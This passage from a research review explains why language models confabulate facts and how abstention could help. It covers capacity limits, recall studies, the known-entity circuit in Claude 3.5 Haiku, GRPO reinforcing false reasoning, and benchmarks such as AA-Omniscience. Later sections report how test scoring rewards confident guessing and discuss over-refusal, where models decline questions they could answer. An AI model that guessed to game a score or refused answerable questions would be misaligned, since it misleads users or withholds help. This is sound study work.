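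Guo and Li prove that filtering claims by score can't remove every false claim and keep the facts if a model makes the best use of its space under the usual logarithmic penalty. A language model can give doubtful claims intermediate scores, which a Bloom filter can't, but such a model gives every fact the same high score, most false claims a score of zero, and the remaining false claims exactly the same score as the facts. A threshold that removed those remaining false claims would remove all the facts too.

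The share of false claims that get the high score depends only on the number of bits available per fact. It is one in four at 2 bits and about one in a thousand at 10 bits. Unless the model rejects everything, the number of bits needed to eliminate these errors grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows. A birthday needs at most 8.5 bits, but a book title or a quotation has far more plausible alternatives.

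Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings. The models had about 0.6 to 2.2 parameters per string. In the model with one parameter per string, some false strings always got high scores alongside the true ones, as predicted. Across the tests, the models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, and separating their scores for true and false strings took only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When Guo and Li increased the penalty for missing a true string, the models recognised more true strings but also accepted many more false ones. The results fit the theory less closely when that penalty was small, because the scores for both true and false strings spread out.

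Guo and Li argue that although chatbots have billions of parameters, arbitrary facts get only a small part of that space. Training gives priority to grammar and reasoning because they improve a model's predictions across far more text. They add that common training methods also discourage pure memorisation. This is plausible, but they have not measured how much space a commercial model has left for arbitrary facts. Real models may also use their space much less efficiently than is possible, in which case a confidence threshold could still catch some of their errors.

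### How recall depends on size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of limited capacity in models that people use. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the index OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the models' 8,913 references against scholarly indexes. Smith and colleagues then gave each reference a score of up to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant.

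They fitted a formula to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises and levels off near 1. The formula gives these scores:

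| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Under this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. But S is an imperfect measure of how often each fact is repeated, because a topic with more papers also has more separate facts.

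The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. The remaining variation partly reflects differences in training, since scores for models of the same size differed by up to 0.23. Smith and colleagues left the other 22 models out of the fit because their sizes were undisclosed or they worked differently, for instance by using only some of their parameters for each token. Of all 38 models, 37 tended to score higher on topics with more literature.

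Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of interference. A network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so the representations overlap and interfere with each other. A concept that appears often in training has a signal strong enough to stand out from the interference, while a rare one gets lost in it. More parameters reduce the interference. The data fit this account but don't rule out others.

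The smallest models mostly filled in a template. The checking service could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with 1 billion parameters. Eight of the nine works it listed on political science were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) under different years. Larger models often cited a real paper but got some details wrong. In the Llama family, the share of references that fully checked out rose from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 72% at 405 billion. The larger model also recalled lesser-known papers. The median paper it recalled correctly had 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the smaller one.

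Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other researchers validated it separately, and it never passed a reference that human reviewers had judged fake. The bigger limitations are that the study covers only English-language scholarly references and is observational, so nobody varied how often a paper appeared in training while holding everything else constant.

### What larger models can and cannot fix

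Larger models know more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with downloadable weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. It left out questions whose answers a model could work out by rule. Accuracy rose in line with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.910), so each tenfold increase in size brought roughly the same gain in accuracy. Storage capacity grows in proportion to size, but obscure questions need much larger models than easy ones, so each further gain in accuracy requires a larger increase in size.

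Li also found that newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month, too small to distinguish from zero. But on reasoning tests, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. Better training can teach a small model more efficient ways to solve problems, but the model can't use them to work out the year a particular museum opened.

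A model needs a very large number of parameters to hold the rarest facts. Smith and colleagues scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures extend the curve far beyond the models it describes, so they are only a rough guide to the number of parameters needed.

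To memorise facts, a model needs repeated exposure to them as well as enough parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. They considered this almost implausible. DeepSeek V4 Pro now has more parameters than that, but pretraining usually goes through its text about once, so a model trains on a fact that appears in only three documents about three times. Lu and colleagues also found that learning new facts can overwrite earlier ones, which is especially damaging to facts that seldom come up again.

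They also found that models store related facts inefficiently. Learning both a company's registration number and which company has that number took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts, though a database can answer both questions from a single record. Basareh and colleagues found that models can save space on other kinds of related facts, such as sibling relationships that hold in both directions. The saving appeared only after a thorough search for good training settings, and disappeared when the search was as limited as in earlier work. Some of the inefficiency may therefore come from how developers train models.

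The main objection to blaming capacity is that models often hold facts they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the text leading up to a fact and asking it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall by asking questions without that text, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might know where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when given the venue.

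The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they did not write out intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, this fell to 11–12%. The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. It could directly recall 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists several other studies in which models held correct answers that they did not give.

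Calderon and colleagues tested only one model family, Google's Gemma 3, across a wide range of sizes. As model size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts the models had failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, but a growing share of their errors involved facts they had stored and could not recall. Some of the failures that Li and Smith and colleagues associate with size may also be failures of recall, because their tests measure what a model produces, not what it has stored.

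Calderon and colleagues' results don't show that storage is no longer a problem, because Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and developers tend to give it priority in training. Li's hardest questions covered more obscure facts. For computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, Li asked for their field and one verifiable detail of their work, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer reliably.

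## How a model registers that it does not know

A model that lacks a fact can avoid stating a false one if its network detects the gap and leads it to abstain. Researchers have found such a mechanism in several models. It depends largely on whether a name is familiar, which only roughly indicates whether the weights hold the particular fact a user wants.

### The known-entity circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a network is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a little text and often matches a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They mapped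 which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, then tested the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

Without the chat format, Haiku continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A base model would do the same, since the name of some sport is the likeliest continuation. When a user asked about Batkin in a chat, Haiku replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

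1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, so refusal is the default.
2. Any name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates features specific to that person, and these activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features. Other features that favour naming a sport then produce the answer "Basketball".

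For Batkin, the last two steps don't happen, so Haiku gives its default refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku said he played a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". Unexpectedly, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so this circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

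The circuit can misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features recovered and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Haiku declined the same question about Joshua Batson, one of the researchers on the study, without any intervention. Karpathy's name was evidently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and Haiku then produced a title that suited his field. A model can therefore be more likely to make up an answer about a moderately famous person than about an obscure one.

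A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its owner, because the name may be common in the training text while the fact seldom appears beside it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and recorded where each person, place or organisation appeared. The models correctly answered only 7.4% of questions in a test of facts about subjects of varying popularity, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text. This may not fully explain the Karpathy example, because Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether Haiku had stored the title of one of his real papers and failed to recall it.

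They also report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes, so evidence from other models matters. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some features responded almost exclusively to known names and others to unknown ones, across all four categories. One of the "unknown" features was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

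Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models. They then amplified the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the three models, and the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's influence from the weights, refusals fell sharply. Post-training therefore seems to attach refusal to a signal that pretraining already created. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

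The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads normally copy facts stored at the position of a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Turning up the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

### Reading the signal

Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, estimates uncertainty without looking inside the network. Software samples several answers to the same question, and a language model groups the ones that mean the same thing, so "14 March" and "the fourteenth of March" go together. The score is

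semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summing over the groups c

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai would form three groups of equal size, with an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1. Three identical answers would score zero. A developer can have the system abstain whenever the score passes some threshold, but the software has to generate several answers to every question.

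A probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer will be right, takes less compute and can make its prediction before the model has written a word. Ferrando and colleagues tried a single feature as a classifier in Gemma 2B, an older chat model. They excluded questions the model refused and measured activity just before each answer. The feature that best separated wrong answers from right ones was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

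The feature's AUROC, a standard score for classifiers, was 73.2%. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, the feature would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is too weak to rely on alone. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers would also flag about half of the right ones. Asking the model directly did not work well either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew unknown names, it leaned towards "yes".

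These signals are least useful for errors that a model repeats consistently. Semantic entropy detects only confabulations, and its score is zero if every sampled answer contains the same misconception. A probe could still catch some of these errors if the network's activity differed when the model made them, but a signal based on familiarity would miss an error like the one about Karpathy. A threshold would also miss the false claims that score as high as facts in Guo and Li's theory.

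Even an accurate uncertainty signal helps only if the system responds by checking or abstaining. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, found support for using uncertainty this way but limited evidence that the benefit carries over to new settings.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a model on questions and answers that include some facts it has not seen before. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that this can make a model give wrong answers about facts it has already learned.

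In one experiment, researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the details of 2,000 of them through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. In four other versions, they replaced the training questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never encountered. The test questions stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy was on facts the model had already been taught.

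| Attribute with unfamiliar facts | Accuracy on that attribute after familiar training | Accuracy after unfamiliar training | Accuracy on real-world questions after unfamiliar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Degree subject | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute more than halved in every case. It also fell on questions about real people and places, where the model scored 19.9% when trained only on familiar facts. A few unfamiliar examples did severe damage when the training data contained no familiar examples of the same attribute, but much less when some familiar ones remained. Dang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used real facts from Wikidata instead of the invented biographies, and they repeated key experiments on models with up to 32 billion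 parameters.

Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention. As the proportion of unfamiliar facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. This would explain why the errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. On reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 16.6% when a new question used nearly the same words to ask something different, but by only 6.7% when it asked the same thing in different words. When they added a penalty for changes in attention, the model lost less accuracy on the affected attribute and on the real-world questions.

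Using familiar facts for the last 20% of the training examples repaired much of the damage and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples throughout the training data helped less. Accuracy also recovered on attributes that the familiar examples did not cover, so the model had probably kept those facts but lost access to them.

Dang and colleagues measured accuracy, not abstention, so they did not directly show that fine-tuning harms the refusal circuit. Fine-tuning may still affect that circuit, because Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature also works partly by reducing attention to names. But neither group tested whether fine-tuning on new facts changes that feature.

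### Memorising its own false statements

Reinforcement learning can teach a model false facts that no document contains, because the model generates them itself. A common method called GRPO samples several responses to a question and usually scores only the final answers. It then raises the probability of every token in the responses that scored above average, including the reasoning before the answer. Suppose the correct answer is Mount Everest, and a model writes in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona, retracts that, and then answers correctly. If that response scores above average, GRPO also makes the false claim about Arizona more likely.

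In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models retain their own false statements. They trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, one about stories and short books and the other about general trivia. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from responses with correct final answers by checking the responses against the story or web sources. It then wrote a multiple-choice question for each false statement, with that statement and three plausible alternatives as the options. Atmakuru and Goyal measured how often a model picked its own false statement before and after the training step that rewarded the response containing it.

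On average, the models picked these statements 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards. For false statements that the models made on questions outside the training set, which earned no reward, the increase was only 0.17 points, so the models had probably not just become more confident in general. Retracting a statement did almost nothing to prevent the increase. On the trivia questions, the increase for retracted statements was within 0.18 points of the increase for the others in every model.

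The effect was generally strongest for the hardest questions, probably because of how GRPO scales each update. It subtracts the average reward for the question from a response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If one response in eight is correct, that response gets a score of about 2.6. If seven in eight are correct, each gets about 0.4. A false statement in the only correct response to a hard question is therefore reinforced much more strongly than one in a correct response to an easy question.

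Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the options with "None of the above", which was correct because all the others were false. After the reward, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often. The false statements persisted through a second round of training, and a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

An increase of about five points is modest, and picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But the models also became more likely to generate the statements in free text after the reward, and between about a quarter and a half of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false fact. Small increases could affect many facts if repeated across a long training run. They would also make errors harder to detect by sampling, since a memorised falsehood is more likely to appear in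 every sample.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but it isn't obvious that this should help them recall arbitrary facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared answers with reasoning switched on and off in each of three models, two from the Gemini 2.5 family and Qwen3-32B. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which needed no intermediate steps, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning raised accuracy for every model on both sets. It also increased the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct, so it helped the models recall facts that they almost never produced when answering directly.

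Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, close to the roughly 28% with real reasoning. The gains on this test reversed beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

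The rest came from recalling related facts. Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the earlier kings in its reasoning. Flash also improved with reasoning switched off when Gekhman and colleagues supplied a list of facts from the reasoning, excluding any that revealed the answer.

Reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for little-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for popular ones.

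These averages conceal some losses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers to the same trivia questions with and without reasoning in Qwen3 models of five sizes:

| Parameters | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
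| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 points |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 points |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 points |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 points |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 points |

The percentages are shares of all the questions. Many of the responses that went wrong contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that the model had access to the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. Some answers would probably have changed between any two runs, however, so reasoning may not have caused every reversal. The grading also counted abstentions as wrong, so the table doesn't show whether reasoning made the models abstain more or less often.

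Training a model to reason has less consistent effects than switching reasoning on. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison of 12 pairs of models with and without such training. In all four pairs where the training combined worked examples with reinforcement learning, the trained model did better on both factual tests, but in most pairs where it used reinforcement learning alone or another model's output, the trained model did worse. The training data and rewards also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a case where one specific change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions, and found none. They consider the question unresolved because few of the studies were designed to answer it.

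On current evidence, switching on reasoning usually lowers the error rate on short factual questions, but a false fact in the reasoning is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Flash's reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other question set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate these gaps. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same question, but they did not insert false facts to test whether these cause wrong answers.

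Keeping only responses whose reasoning contained facts, all of them correct, would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to an estimated 31.3%. The model could not apply this filter using only its own weights, because the checker had to look the facts up on the web.

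## Whether training a model to say "I don't know" removes the problem

The main alternative to a separate memory is to use post-training to teach a model to abstain when an answer it can't check is too likely to be wrong. This needs no database and may not even need a large model. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. They point out that a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. They think models keep guessing mainly because the tests that developers want them to pass reward guessing.

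### How tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Any guess that might be right therefore raises the expected score, even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, since at least one must be above zero. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on every such test, although most people would rather rely on the model that abstains.

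They also looked at how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, where a software fix either passes its tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing false facts. Four of the ten also use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

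### The confidence rule

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average value of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t, so a model maximizes its average score by following the instruction. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of an answer would then lose 0.6 points on average by giving it, whereas under ordinary scoring it would gain 0.6. Setting t to zero gives ordinary scoring.

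Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have used penalties too, but usually without telling the model how large they are. Kalai and colleagues object that no single model can then be best, because the right amount of caution depends on a penalty the model isn't told. If the question states the confidence threshold for answering, one model can be best at every threshold.

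Kalai and colleagues call the ability to adapt in this way behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it without having the model report a probability, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. They leave open whether existing models would pass this test.

They also want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing. The same argument applies to models that can search, since guessing still scores higher than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

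The effect on training can be calculated for GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. Suppose a model produces eight responses, of which one is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". Under ordinary scoring, the right response gets a score of about 2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each, so training discourages the abstention exactly as much as the wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 for errors, the right response gets 2.0, the abstention gets 1.4 and each wrong answer gets −0.6. Training now reinforces the abstention, though less than the right answer. If seven responses were right and one was an abstention, training would discourage the abstention with or without the penalty.

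### What the SimpleQA figures imply

In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini compares better with the older o4-mini when wrong answers are penalized. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong. The older model therefore attempted 51 more questions but got only two more right. When it gave an answer, o4-mini was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

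At a threshold of 50%, where an error loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. At 75%, the scores are −201 and −56. The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only for someone who would accept answers with less than about a 4% chance of being right. But a program that declined every question would score zero, higher than either model at both thresholds, so gpt-5-thinking-mini was still answering many questions that it should have declined.

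These two OpenAI models differ in more than their tendency to abstain, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a training reward. The comparison does show that a model can make far fewer errors with almost the same number of right answers.

### A benchmark that penalises errors

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a larger test in November 2025, citing Kalai and colleagues' argument. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics from business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, tried them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough, and rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a 2020 Privy Council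 case, because many cases address the subject. Every answer is short and exact, such as a name, date or number.

The models get no documents or search tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the correct figure is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Two of the resulting measures are

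net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a 50% threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule.

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, getting 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%.

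General ability was a poor predictor of these scores. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored below the leading models of the time on most other tests, did better than newer models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. No model led in every field. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

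### A year of scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 private questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 2026). The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, although most models' scores changed little. The average drop was 2 points and the median drop was 0.6.

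| Date | Version | Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| November 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 13 |
| Early 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| September 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 |
| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 |

Each model's share of wrong answers is calculated from its accuracy and net score. All of these models led the table at the time except Fable 5.1, which was one point behind GPT-6 Astra.

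The two Gemini models in the table are the best evidence for abstention. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the older model's lead mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. The table shows that model's results at launch. Artificial Analysis later listed its accuracy as 56% and its successor's as 55%, but the successor gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the older model had at launch. Very little of that improvement can have come from knowing more, so the newer model must have abstained, or given a partly correct answer, where the older one would have stated something false.

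Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5.1 and gave only about half as many wrong answers. The change in test version is unlikely to explain this, because most models did slightly worse on version 1.1.

### Choosing how cautious a model should be

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Fable 5.2 well ahead on both accuracy and net score. The model failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, including 12% that it answered wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12/21).

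Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious. At medium reasoning effort, its hallucination rate is 4%, the lowest of any model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 11% at high effort, with 58% accuracy. At that setting, Carbon gets about 5% of the questions wrong and leaves about 37% unanswered or only partly answered, compared with about half for an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

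Which of these models is best depends on how much an error costs. The last three columns below apply Kalai and colleagues' penalties to the published results, per 100 questions:

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
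| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

(The scores use unrounded shares of wrong answers. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate of 50%.)

Fable 5.2 easily scores highest when the penalty for an error is one point. It is level with the two Gemini models when the penalty is three points, and falls far below a program that never answers when the penalty is nine. Argon, which gives the fewest correct answers, comes first at the nine-point penalty. However, the prompts did not mention these penalties. A behaviourally calibrated Fable 5.2 would abstain more often and score higher if the prompt set a 90% confidence threshold for answering.

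The hallucination rate on its own can be misleading. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to get wrong. A model can also have a very low rate because it attempts almost no questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the older version of the test in September, at 1%. Artificial Analysis had earlier reported a low of 17% among larger models, for Grok 4.20.

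### Lost answers and over-refusal

Abstention has a cost even for a model that knows exactly how likely it is to be right. Imagine such a model facing questions on which its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If it answers everything, it gets half right. If it answers only when its confidence is above t, the shares are

right = (1 − t²)/2  wrong = (1 − t)²/2

At t = 0.75, the model gets about 22% of questions right and 3% wrong, and abstains on the remaining 75%. This avoids 47 wrong answers per 100 questions but also loses 28 right ones. At t = 0.9, it gets only 9.5% right and 0.5% wrong, and abstains on the other 90%. Better calibration can't recover the lost right answers, because each was a guess that happened to be correct.

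Leading models do much better than this imaginary one, presumably because they are nearly certain of many facts. They can still decline questions that they would have answered correctly, which researchers call over-refusal. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon got 10 more right than Argon and only two or three more wrong. Argon may have been declining questions that it could have answered, or Carbon may have more facts stored. AA-Omniscience can't distinguish these explanations, because it counts an abstention the same whether or not the model had the fact stored. Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall many facts they have stored, which makes the first explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

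Some over-refusal would even improve a model's published hallucination rate. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 declined one that it now answers correctly. Its accuracy would fall from 79% to 78%, but its hallucination rate would also fall, from about 57% to 55%, because its 12 wrong answers would make up 12 of 22 failures instead of 12 of 21.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests into an overall ranking, with a weight of 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for the hallucination rate. If Fable 5.2 withheld a correct answer, it would lose 0.10 points for lower accuracy and gain 0.13 for a lower hallucination rate. Its index score would rise slightly, even though it gave just as many false answers. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since it always rises with a correct answer and falls with a wrong one.

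The index partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because it adds a penalty for errors to a ranking that developers watch. But the penalty has only a small weight, and another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that still counts only correct answers.

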